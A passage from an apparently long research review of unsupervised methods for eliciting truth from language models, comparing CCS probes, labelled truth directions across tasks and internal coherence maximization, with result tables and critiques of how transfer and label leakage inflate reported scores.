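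Their main measure compares the probe with a baseline that always picks the response the model finds more probable. They subtract the baseline's accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the new task, then divide the difference by the accuracy the model can reach when trained on that task. A score of 0 means the probe matches the baseline. The table gives these scores in percent, along with accuracy when the training and test data come from the same dataset.

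| Method | Accuracy without transfer | Benchmark | Extreme changes | Probes for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, with labels | 86 | 12 | 7 | 14 |
| Contrast pairs, with labels | 85 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| CCS | 53 | 4 | −20 | 16 |
| Random guessing | 50 | −1 | −24 | 8 |

Clymer and colleagues describe CCS's performance on the benchmark as competitive, and its 16 percent is the highest score in the last column. But random guessing also scores well in that column, because the baseline often does worse than chance on those tasks. On questions that ask for a wrong answer, for example, the requested response was the more probable one only 18 percent of the time, so random guessing would score about 33 percent by the column's measure.

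CCS was only 53 percent accurate on the task it was trained on, which explains its other results. It had found almost nothing there, so we can learn little from the benchmark about whether a good CCS direction would transfer. The information was available, since a method that used the same contrast pairs with labels reached 85 percent.

CCS beat random guessing on each of the 15 benchmark tasks, by about five points on average and 14 at most. This might be a small but real signal, or it might come from the scoring. Clymer and colleagues used the original CCS code, and if they kept its rule of choosing whichever sign scores better, no CCS result could fall below chance.

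A 2025 result supports this. Wen and colleagues fitted CCS on Alpaca, where the task is also to judge responses to instructions, and it reached 53 percent accuracy. It reached 67 percent on school mathematics problems and 63 percent on TruthfulQA. Each figure is for the best layer and the better sign, and comes from fitting and testing on the same dataset, so it doesn't measure transfer. The results suggest that in newer work CCS often has difficulty even on the dataset it was fitted on.

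### Low loss without truth

A probe that fails to find truth can still satisfy the CCS objective almost perfectly. Levinstein and Herrmann fitted CCS probes to LLaMA 30b on simple statements about science and companies, each paired with its negation. The table shows their results at three of the model's 60 layers.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average verdict on plain statements | Average verdict on negated statements |
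|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At layers 60 and 56, the probes had learned to detect negation. They classified nearly every plain statement as true and nearly every negated one as false. These answers were confident and consistent but wrong about half the time. At layer 52, the probes had learned something else that met the objective but was unrelated to truth.

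With a linear probe, centring would largely prevent the first of these outcomes, because the probe's raw scores would have the same average on plain and negated statements. The probes in the table, however, had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could draw curved boundaries. A curved boundary can separate two clouds of points that share a centre but differ in shape, for example if one is tall and the other wide. The result is therefore clear evidence of a problem with CCS when the probes are flexible, but less direct evidence about the linear version.

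Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and settings, and accuracy stayed between 50 and 57 percent, so the hidden layer may not be the only cause, and the model may be another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* hypothesizes that the failures of Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes on negation depended more on the model than on the probe. Linear CCS has done better on simple statements elsewhere. Schouten and Bloem got near-perfect results at the answer word on cities, Spanish vocabulary and comparisons of numbers, though they too fitted and tested on the same dataset.

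Roger's probes were usually right on new questions despite a high loss, while these probes had a very low loss but were right only about half the time. A researcher without labels therefore can't use the loss to tell whether a probe is accurate.

### What the tests borrow from the target task

In a strict transfer test, a probe would use only the question being classified. Most of these tests also use other information from the new task, and each extra piece can raise the score.

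The choice of sign matters most, because Burns and colleagues made it separately for each test dataset. If a probe were 70 percent accurate on one new dataset and 30 percent accurate on another, their rule would flip the second result to 70 percent. The average would then be 70 percent instead of 50, and the probe would appear to transfer well. Garg lists a published example of such a reversal, in which a probe trained with labels on "x is larger than y" was only 7 percent accurate when tested on "x is smaller than y" in Llama-2-13B. Under the CCS rule, this would count as 93 percent. Researchers could easily avoid the problem by choosing the sign once, on the training dataset, and keeping it for every test dataset.

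Centring with the target dataset's averages needs no labels, but it requires a batch of questions from the new task. Suppose that a new pair of answer words shifts every text ending in "Positive" by 3 along the probe's direction and every text ending in "Negative" by −3, while truth shifts a text by only 1 either way. With averages from the old task, the probe would answer "Positive" every time and score 50 percent, while with averages from the new one it would be right every time. Some of the success across different answer words may therefore come from the new averages. Using them is reasonable for sorting a large pile of unanswered questions, but not for checking a single answer as it appears. GENIES has a stricter rule, under which a method may use only one target example at a time.

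The choice of layer is a smaller problem for the original experiments, which used the last layer by default. For models with an encoder and a decoder, Burns and colleagues chose between the two by the CCS loss, which uses no labels. In the 2024 comparison, the author picked the best of 1,440 probes by their accuracy on other datasets, so its 92.8 percent is not a guide to how well a probe chosen without those results would do. The choice of layer also mattered in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which used labelled probes to detect unanswerable questions. Transfer failed a test set in advance in four of six models when the layer was chosen for its accuracy across all the datasets, and in all six when it was chosen on the training dataset alone.

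Finally, centring depends on balanced classes, and imbalance can change the score a lot. Suppose a probe points exactly along the truth direction, each text's score shifts up by 1 if the text is true and down by 1 if it is false, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each score. On a balanced dataset, the probe picks the right half of a pair 92 percent of the time. If "Yes" is right 90 percent of the time, accuracy falls to about 65 percent even though the direction is still perfect, while always answering "Yes" would score 90 percent.

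## How far directions fitted with labels transfer

CCS can find a truth direction shared by several tasks only if the model has one. One way to check is to fit a probe with correct labels on one task and test it on another. If the probe still works on the second task, a shared direction exists, and a coherence objective could in principle find it. If the probe fails, the model may have no shared direction, or fitting to the labels may have produced a direction that works only on the training task.

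A labelled probe is therefore a comparison for CCS, but its score is not a strict upper limit. Even a probe trained with labels on the target task can score below what is possible on that task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, probes trained on other MMLU questions generally had a lower AUROC than probes trained on simple statements about animals, cities and similar topics. Overfitting is a likely reason. With 3,990 MMLU training examples and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a linear probe had enough weights to fit almost any labels perfectly.

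### From simple statements to exam questions

The same study provides some of the best evidence for a shared direction. The researchers trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. The researchers concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

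Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes were almost perfect on city statements in Llama-2-7B, even though probes trained with labels don't transfer to negated statements in that model.

The researchers then trained probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes beat chance on every topic, though "or" was harder on three of them. The probes also beat chance on MMLU and TriviaQA. Worked examples in the prompt generally helped, and on MMLU, making three of the five examples wrong made almost no difference.

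In one application, Llama-3.1-8B produced 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3 percent of them were right. The probe accepted 80.3 percent of the answers, of which 64.1 percent were right. These figures imply that it accepted about 93 percent of the right answers and 65 percent of the wrong ones. Some signal therefore carried over from statements like "The salmon is a fish" to the model's own trivia answers, but at this threshold the probe still accepted most of the wrong answers.

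### Seven datasets with different directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B model answer questions from seven datasets and used another language model to judge whether each answer was right. They then fitted a probe on each dataset to predict those judgments from Qwen's activation at the end of the answer.

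Probes for three datasets of general factual questions transferred to one another's datasets, but the biology probe and the two mathematics probes did not transfer well to other subjects. The cosine similarity between two probes is 1 if their directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs, but above 0.7 for the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. More similar probes tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

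Probes trained on six datasets together still transferred poorly to the seventh, accepting on average 52 percent of its right answers and 34 percent of its wrong ones. The researchers then built a probe for the seventh dataset as a weighted sum of the other six probes, using the seventh dataset's labels to choose the weights. This also did worse than an ordinary probe trained on that dataset, so at least part of the direction needed for the seventh dataset was missing from the other six probes.

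A single probe trained on all seven datasets came close to matching the separate probes, but this doesn't by itself show that the datasets share a direction. If one feature marks right answers in biology and stays constant in mathematics, and a second feature does the reverse, a probe that adds the two works in both subjects even though the model represents nothing common to them. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the datasets, which fits this explanation.

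### Why low cosine similarity proves little

The failed transfers are better evidence against a shared direction than the low cosines. As Roger's twenty orthogonal probes showed, directions at right angles can sort the same statements into the same two groups. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a measure that takes this into account:

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

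Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Ordinary cosine similarity is the same formula without Σ. With Σ, the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so differences between the probes count only if they affect the scores. In Llama-3.3-70B, each activation had 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 dimensions.

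Across pairs of datasets, the new measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine. This explains less than it seems to, because the probe trained on the target dataset was almost perfect there, so any probe whose scores closely followed it had to do well too. Still, the result shows that researchers can't infer separate representations of truth from a low ordinary cosine.

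### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues tested whether difficulty limits transfer. They kept the subject fixed, mostly the locations of cities, and increased the number of steps needed to check a statement. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain city statements worked well on negated statements and on two statements joined by "and". It did much worse on statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country.

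Training on an easier counting task did not fix this. A probe trained on lists of two cities was nearly perfect on such lists, but its AUROC was only about 0.6 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached about 0.8 on them. So about half of the drop from 1.0 to 0.6 occurred because truth was harder to read from the activations for longer lists, and the other half because the direction did not transfer. The difficulty began with lists of three cities, perhaps because the model can check a list of two by comparing two facts, without counting. Similarly, in arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC of about 0.65 on sums with three.

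These results don't show that the model represents the truth of harder statements along a different direction. Poulis and colleagues labelled each statement by its correct answer and left the link to the model's own performance for future work. If the model can't count the cities, it may have no representation of the answer for a probe to find.

The truth direction also changed substantially when the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Other ways of asking for a judgement gave similar directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the added question let probes trained on arithmetic transfer almost perfectly to simple facts, while unrelated words of the same length did not. In two Gemma models, transfer improved on different pairs of tasks. Transfer from simple facts to counting remained poor with every prompt. CCS prompts also ask a question and supply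 an answer, so the results with instructions are probably more relevant to CCS than those without.

### Transfer that wording can't explain

Two datasets may share clues in their wording, so Garg compares each transferred probe with the wording-only classifier described earlier. To choose this classifier, Garg tries several that use only a statement's words, pairs of neighbouring words and short runs of characters, and keeps the one that does best on held-out statements from the training dataset. The transfer floor is this classifier's accuracy on the target dataset. The table lists it beside the accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's probes.

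| Training data | Test data | Wording only | Llama-2-13B probe | Llama-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated Spanish vocabulary | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the probes performed almost perfectly where wording gave no clue to the truth. The second row is also evidence that the probes weren't tracking text probability. The link between text probability and truth reverses under negation, so a probe that tracked probability would have done badly on much of its own training data and well below chance on the negated Spanish vocabulary. This is some of the strongest evidence that truth, or something very close to it, has a common direction across topics.

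In the last two rows, the floor is below chance because the clues reverse. For example, the wording classifier had learned some pairs of cities and countries, and adding "not" flips the label of every pair. The 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 on "smaller than" suggests it had also learned a clue that reverses, such as whether the larger number comes first. The 70B model did better than the 13B model on "smaller than" but worse on negated cities, so a larger model does not reliably prevent reversals.

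Both successful probes had been trained on a type of statement together with its opposite. The contrast pairs in CCS don't give the same protection against learning probability instead of truth. Training with labels penalises a probe that tracks probability whenever a probable statement is false. CCS doesn't penalise it, because a probe that calls the likelier answer true and the less likely one false is perfectly consistent.

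### One shared direction or many

*Truth is Universal* asked in 2024 whether models have one general truth direction or several narrow ones. Ying and colleagues argue that models have both, along with directions that work for some subjects but not others. They tested five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A probe trained on any one type transferred well to the others but failed on two other datasets. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie.

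A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, including those two. Ying and colleagues take this as proof of a general direction, although they suggest it might be a sum of narrower ones, as in the biology and mathematics example. The transfer between the five types is better evidence, because those probes were not trained on any data from the target type. However, a language model wrote the statements for four of the types, and its false statements may share a style. Garg's floor would be a useful check.

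They also found evidence of narrow directions. After they removed the general directions from the activations, new probes could still separate true from false statements of the type they were trained on, but were close to chance on other types. In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the activations along most narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing them along a general direction slightly reduced it. A direction that is useful for detecting truth may therefore have little effect on how the model chooses its answers.

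Much of the remaining disagreement may come from differences in what the studies measured. Some probes judge a given statement, while others judge an answer the model has just written. When a model gives a wrong answer, it often has no better one, so there may be no sign of falsehood to detect. The probe might then have to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could differ between biology and mathematics. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, 2025) also reports that generalization to model-generated datasets remains difficult, although the trivia result above shows that some transfer to generated answers is possible.

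The layer matters too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, where Poulis and colleagues found a general truth direction about as strong as one that reverses under negation. By layer 16 the general direction was stronger, so the negation failures on two topics might disappear a few layers later. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma also found that the truth directions for statements with and without added context were roughly at right angles in early layers but converged in the middle ones. Layer choice is less likely to explain the results of Azizian and colleagues, which were similar at the last layer and three quarters of the way through the model.

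The studies' results agree most on the effect of task difficulty. In experiments by both Azizian and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues, directions transfer well for simple factual recall but often do not for tasks that need calculation.

### What this predicts for CCS

If one truth direction is prominent in every task, CCS should find it on any of them and lose little accuracy in transfer. If each task has its own direction, CCS could still do well on individual tasks but should transfer only between similar ones. If models have both kinds, the result depends on which is more prominent in the training pairs. We can't tell from the CCS loss which one the probe found.

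Training CCS on many tasks at once does not guarantee a probe that scores true statements consistently across them, because of the sign ambiguity. Suppose two tasks have separate truth directions, a and b. A probe along a + b has a low loss, but so does one along a − b, which gives true statements high scores on the first task and low scores on the second. With ten separate directions, there are 512 such combinations if a probe and its reverse count as one, and only one of them scores true statements the same way on every task.

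Burns and colleagues' single probe for all ten datasets was about as accurate as ten separate probes. If they chose its sign separately for each dataset, as they did in their transfer tests, this result is compatible with either one shared direction or a different direction for each dataset. Using the same sign throughout would help to distinguish these possibilities, because if the directions differ, accuracy on some datasets should fall well below 50 percent.

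Harder tasks should be a bigger problem for CCS than for labelled probes, because CCS tends to find directions along which activations vary widely. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction accounted for 17 percent of the variation in activations for plain city statements. For lists of five cities, it accounted for only about 1 percent, while another direction accounted for 43 percent. These figures come from single statements, and subtracting the two halves of a contrast pair might remove some of the competing variation. Unless the subtraction removes most of that variation, CCS is likely to find a direction that tracks something other than truth, even where a labelled probe can still find a truth signal.

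## Searching for coherent labels: internal coherence maximization

Unlike CCS, internal coherence maximization searches for labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another. Wen and colleagues published the method in June 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. They aimed to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task) on labels it had generated itself.

Each item in the dataset is a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", and its label is the next word, "True" or "False". If a prompt contains several labelled claims and then an unlabelled one, a language model tends to continue the pattern. The probabilities it gives to "True" and "False" measure how well the earlier labels predict the next one. ICM uses base models, which have been trained only to predict text and have not been trained as chatbots.

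### The score

ICM gives a set of labelled items D the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D), the mutual predictability, is a sum of logarithms. For each labelled item, ICM puts all the other labelled items in the prompt and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to this item's label. The logarithm is zero if the model is certain of the label and more negative the less probable the label is. I(D) counts contradictions, using simple rules such as "two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be true". The constant α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

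They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works. Hacking them means making them pass without solving the problem.)

There are 16 ways to label these statements true or false. Statements 1 and 2 must get opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4, which leaves four consistent labellings. The table gives the scores at α = 50 for three of these and for the labelling in which every statement is labelled true. The probabilities are invented, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

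| Labels for 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | α · P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.7 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.3 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

Logical consistency can't distinguish the first three rows. Mutual predictability rules out the third, which favours honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so neither pair helps predict the other. Mutual predictability also favours the first row over the second, but only because the model learned from its training text that people call honesty harmless. CCS would give the first two rows the same loss. ICM can therefore settle the sign ambiguity without labels if the model already connects the word "True" with the right answers.

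The last row shows why mutual predictability is not enough. A long run of "True" is easy to continue, so labelling everything the same way makes every label predictable. The contradictions should count against this useless labelling, but with α at 50 they subtract only 4 points here, and it still scores highest. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

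The consistency rules matter more for some tasks than others. When Wen and colleagues removed them, results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse. On Alpaca, where the task is to say which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label.

### The search

A set of 2,000 items has too many possible labellings to score them all, so ICM uses a search based on simulated annealing. This standard method accepts some changes for the worse, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck on the first fairly good solution.

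1. Label a few items at random, usually eight, and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items that a consistency rule links to a labelled one are 100 times as likely to come up.
3. Put all the other labelled items in the prompt, and give this item whichever label the model finds more probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination of labels for the two items and choose the one with the highest score.
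5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it is higher, keep the change. If it is lower by an amount d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is the "temperature". Then return to step 2.

The temperature starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 rounds. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61 percent chance of being accepted in the first round and a 2 percent chance after 1,000 rounds.

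Suppose the search over the four statements starts by randomly labeling statement 1 ("Lying is more harmless than honesty") true. If the model gives that label a probability of 0.4, the score is −45.8. The search then picks statement 2, because it is linked to statement 1, and the model gives "True" the higher probability for it. The two statements can't both be true, so the search compares the two consistent options and chooses the one that makes statement 1 false, which corrects the initial mistake. If both labels now have a probability of 0.8, the score rises to −22.3 and the search keeps the change.

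The model next labels statement 3 false. Even if each of the three labels now has a probability of 0.85, the score falls slightly, to −24.4, because the sum has another negative term. At this stage the search would accept the change about 71 percent of the time. Labelling statement 4 true then raises every probability to 0.9 and the score to −21.1, the figure in the first row of the table.

The results depend on how many random labels the search starts with. With none, the model has little information about the task and does hardly better than guessing, while random labels on every item often leave the search stuck. When Wen and colleagues started with only wrong labels on TruthfulQA, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell only moderately, so a few bad labels don't usually lead the search to the reversed answers.

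### Results on four tasks

The main experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the model had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. The first three columns of the table give the percent accuracy of a model fine-tuned on labels from the source named in the column heading, and the last gives the accuracy of a CCS probe.

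| Task | ICM labels | Golden or human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 53.0 |

On the first two tasks, ICM came within about a point of the golden labels. On Alpaca it did better than human labels, though the human labels came from one annotator per item, while the test answers were the majority vote of four people. Labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model trained with human feedback, never did as well as ICM's.

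The comparison with CCS is less direct. CCS fits a linear probe to the activations of an unchanged model, whereas the ICM result comes from fine-tuning the model on ICM's labels. Some of the 28-point difference on TruthfulQA may therefore come from fine-tuning rather than from better labels. A fair test would fit a probe to ICM's labels or fine-tune the model on labels from CCS.

Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very skeptical of results so close to those from real labels. They repeated the search on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku base model.

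The fourth task was the author-gender comparison of blog posts described earlier. ICM's success on it is the paper's best evidence that the method can go beyond what people could label themselves.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and made pairs of poems in which exactly one did. They asked the model only which poem was better, without indicating this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. The concept must already be salient in the model, because the search has no other information about it.

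### Labels and tests from the same task

As with TruthfulQA, the training and test items for the other tasks came from the same collection, so none of these results measures transfer across tasks. The fine-tuned model was tested on new questions, but the question format, answer type and meaning of "True" stayed the same.

The closest thing to transfer is their work on reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that score well. In June 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained with an ICM reward model beat its counterpart trained with human labels. The 2026 revision used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers used ICM to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest", trained a reward model on these labels,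 and used it to train an assistant on mathematics, code and instruction following. This assistant only matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

Labels for general preferences were thus useful on more specific tasks, but did worse than human labels where answers are plainly right or wrong. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were of higher quality on those tasks. Tests of the reward models fit this pattern. Most of the models scored near chance on two hard test sets, one mathematical, while the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66 percent. These results don't show whether a direction or rule for truth transferred, because a response can be more helpful for many reasons besides correctness.

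The reward model also used a different algorithm. The responses were too long for the labelled items to fit into one prompt, so the researchers split the items into groups, fine-tuned a model on all but one group, and used it to relabel the group left out. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was most confident in. This variant still predicts labels from other labels and removes contradictions, but it never computes the score or rejects a change that lowers it.

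No published study appears to have fitted ICM on one truth task and tested the result on another. Later work has applied ICM to new subjects, but with the same design. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) discuss whether ICM generalizes across moral frameworks, but they ran it on each framework separately instead of carrying labels from one to the next. ICM raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 65 to 86 percent on everyday moral judgements, but only from 52 to 60 percent on judging which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

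One developer trained on one dataset and tested on others. *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, used ICM to label solutions to GSM8K problems as correct or incorrect, and trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to prefer those labelled correct. The model's score rose from 63.2 to 66.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, but fell from 10.0 to 6.67 percent on a mathematics competition and from 12.2 to 8.4 on a general test of chatbots.

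These changes are hard to interpret. The gain on MATH-500 is 14 problems out of 500, about what chance could produce, and the loss on the competition is one problem out of 30. The tests also measure how well the model solves problems rather than how well it tells true answers from false ones. A model could get better at solving problems by practising a style of working, without any change in how it judges truth.

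To test transfer properly, researchers could simply label GSM8K solutions with ICM, put the labeled solutions in a prompt or fine-tune on them, and then ask the model to judge TruthfulQA answers. They would need to compare the results with those from golden and random GSM8K labels, because random labels help a great deal.

### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM produce its results. Using the same datasets and similar settings, they built simple methods that leave out the search for mutually predictable labels. They measured how much each method closed the gap between zero-shot accuracy (with no examples in the prompt) and accuracy with golden labels. For example, if zero-shot accuracy were 50 percent and accuracy with golden labels were 70 percent, a method that reached 65 percent would close 75 percent of the gap.

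The simplest method puts a few examples in the prompt and labels half of them true and half false at random. This recovered between 53 and 93 percent of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of golden labels. Four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. The random labels contain no information about which answers are right, but the examples show the model what the task is and that it should answer "True" or "False".

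Bootstrapped few-shot prompting uses the model's own predictions as examples. Shrivastava and colleagues first had the model label some items without any examples. They then used eight of these predictions, half "True" and half "False", as examples in prompts to label new items. Those new predictions served as examples in a longer prompt with 128 items. A wrong prediction in the first round can cause errors in the second, but if the examples are right more often than not, each round tends to be more accurate than the last.

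Enforcing consistency between labels also helped. The Alpaca data includes each pair of responses twice, once with the claim that A is better and once with the claim that B is better. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.8 for the first claim and 0.7 for the second. Judged separately, both claims would be labelled true, even though they contradict each other. The consistent method compares the two probabilities and labels only the first claim true. This removes the model's general bias towards "True", much as centring the activations does in CCS.

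| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The fine-tuning figures start from the untrained model and compare each method with fine-tuning on golden labels. Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions that were made consistent but not bootstrapped performed almost as well as fine-tuning on golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. Using only the model's most confident predictions as examples added little when there was more than one round.

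Bootstrapping also takes far less computation. Every time ICM evaluates a label, it must recompute the probability of all the others, so the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items takes at least about 33,000 predictions, many of them with very long prompts. Shrivastava and colleagues needed several hours to do this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore used bootstrapping instead of ICM when they tested such methods on harder datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

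### Reasons to discount some of the original results

Part of the apparent gain came from a weak starting point. The prompts in the original code ended with a space. Llama models usually treat a space as the start of the next word, so ending a prompt with one is unusual and often leads the model to predict a number next. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space, accuracy improved slightly without examples and more with randomly labelled ones. On author gender, they measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75 percent, compared with Wen and colleagues' 65 or so, and were not sure why the results differed. Golden labels gave about 78 percent, which left a gap of only about three points, and bootstrapping closed it. The model could evidently do this task better than people without any search for coherent labels.

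The problem with TruthfulQA is more serious because it is the benchmark most directly about truth. Under the consistency rule Wen and colleagues describe for it, two different answers can't both be true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the implemented rule used the golden labels, requiring two answers to the same question to get the same label if their golden labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

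Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest European city that does not host its country's government. The dataset includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as answers, all of them false. A model's prediction for Saint Petersburg might be uncertain, because it is a big city and not a capital. But this rule gives all four answers the same label, and the model can easily label London false because it hosts the British government, so the other three must be false too. An ordinary logical rule would only forbid labeling two of the cities as the biggest, and would leave open whether Saint Petersburg was the right answer.

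ICM's score of 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA is therefore not fully unsupervised. The leak probably doesn't explain most of the score, since Wen and colleagues found only moderately worse results without any consistency rule. But it could easily account for a few points, which is enough to cast doubt on the claim that ICM matches golden labels there.

Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM with the official code. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75 percent accuracy, then collapsed to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 items. On author gender, they rose to about 65 percent, then drifted down to 60 percent. The researchers confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues and heard from others who had similar trouble. Stopping the search at its peak would not solve this, because finding the peak requires correct labels.

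Other researchers have got the method to work. Alizadeh and colleagues report that ICM's labels on moral judgements were at least 81 percent accurate in all four models they tried. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict how different groups answer survey questions. They ran the search from several random starts and kept the highest-scoring result, which may have protected them from bad runs. They also warn that the settings may need adjusting for each dataset.

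The size of the dataset matters too. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 items, as in the original experiments, to about 30,000 made fine-tuning on golden labels roughly 10 points more accurate. The unsupervised methods improved much less, and in most cases not at all. Some fell to between 50 and 55 percent accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size, so it might do better. Their explanation is that the model learns something new from a large set of correct labels, while a small set mostly brings out what it can already do. If so, matching golden labels on 2,000 items was a fairly easy test.

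### A probe built on the same idea

ICM's objective can also be used to fit a probe, which allows a more direct comparison with CCS. In a comment on the announcement by Wen and colleagues, Roger, a co-author of the paper, described a version that works on activations instead of prompts. It searches for labels that follow the consistency rules and minimize a linear probe's error on held-out items. To measure that error, it splits the items into groups, fits a probe on all groups but one, tests it on the group left out, and repeats this for each group.

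Roger tried this on Llama 2 13B with 100 unlabelled training items per dataset. On most datasets, though not on news topics, the probe recovered about 100 percent of the gap to a supervised probe. Shrivastava and colleagues compared the probe with CCS on several datasets and found that the two performed about equally well, with both often very close to the supervised baseline. Roger's result is therefore weaker evidence for mutual predictability than it first appeared.

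They explain this by the shape of the data. Suppose the activations form two groups with a wide gap between them. A probe fitted to some of the items will predict the rest easily if the labels follow the gap, but will make many mistakes near the boundary if the labels cut through the middle of a group. Mutual predictability therefore favours a direction with a wide gap, as the confidence loss in CCS does. The consistency rules serve the same purpose in both methods.

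In activation space, the two coherence objectives are nearly the same, so ICM's probe should have the same weakness. It would pick out sentiment instead of truth wherever sentiment divides the items more cleanly, as CCS did on the common-sense questions in COPA. The probe also doesn't resolve the sign ambiguity, since Roger scored it under whichever sign gave the higher AUROC. Only the prompt-based version of ICM can use the meaning of the word "True". However, these comparisons used standard probing datasets, and nobody has reported how the ICM-style probe does on Alpaca, where CCS found almost nothing.

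### How much is left for coherence to explain

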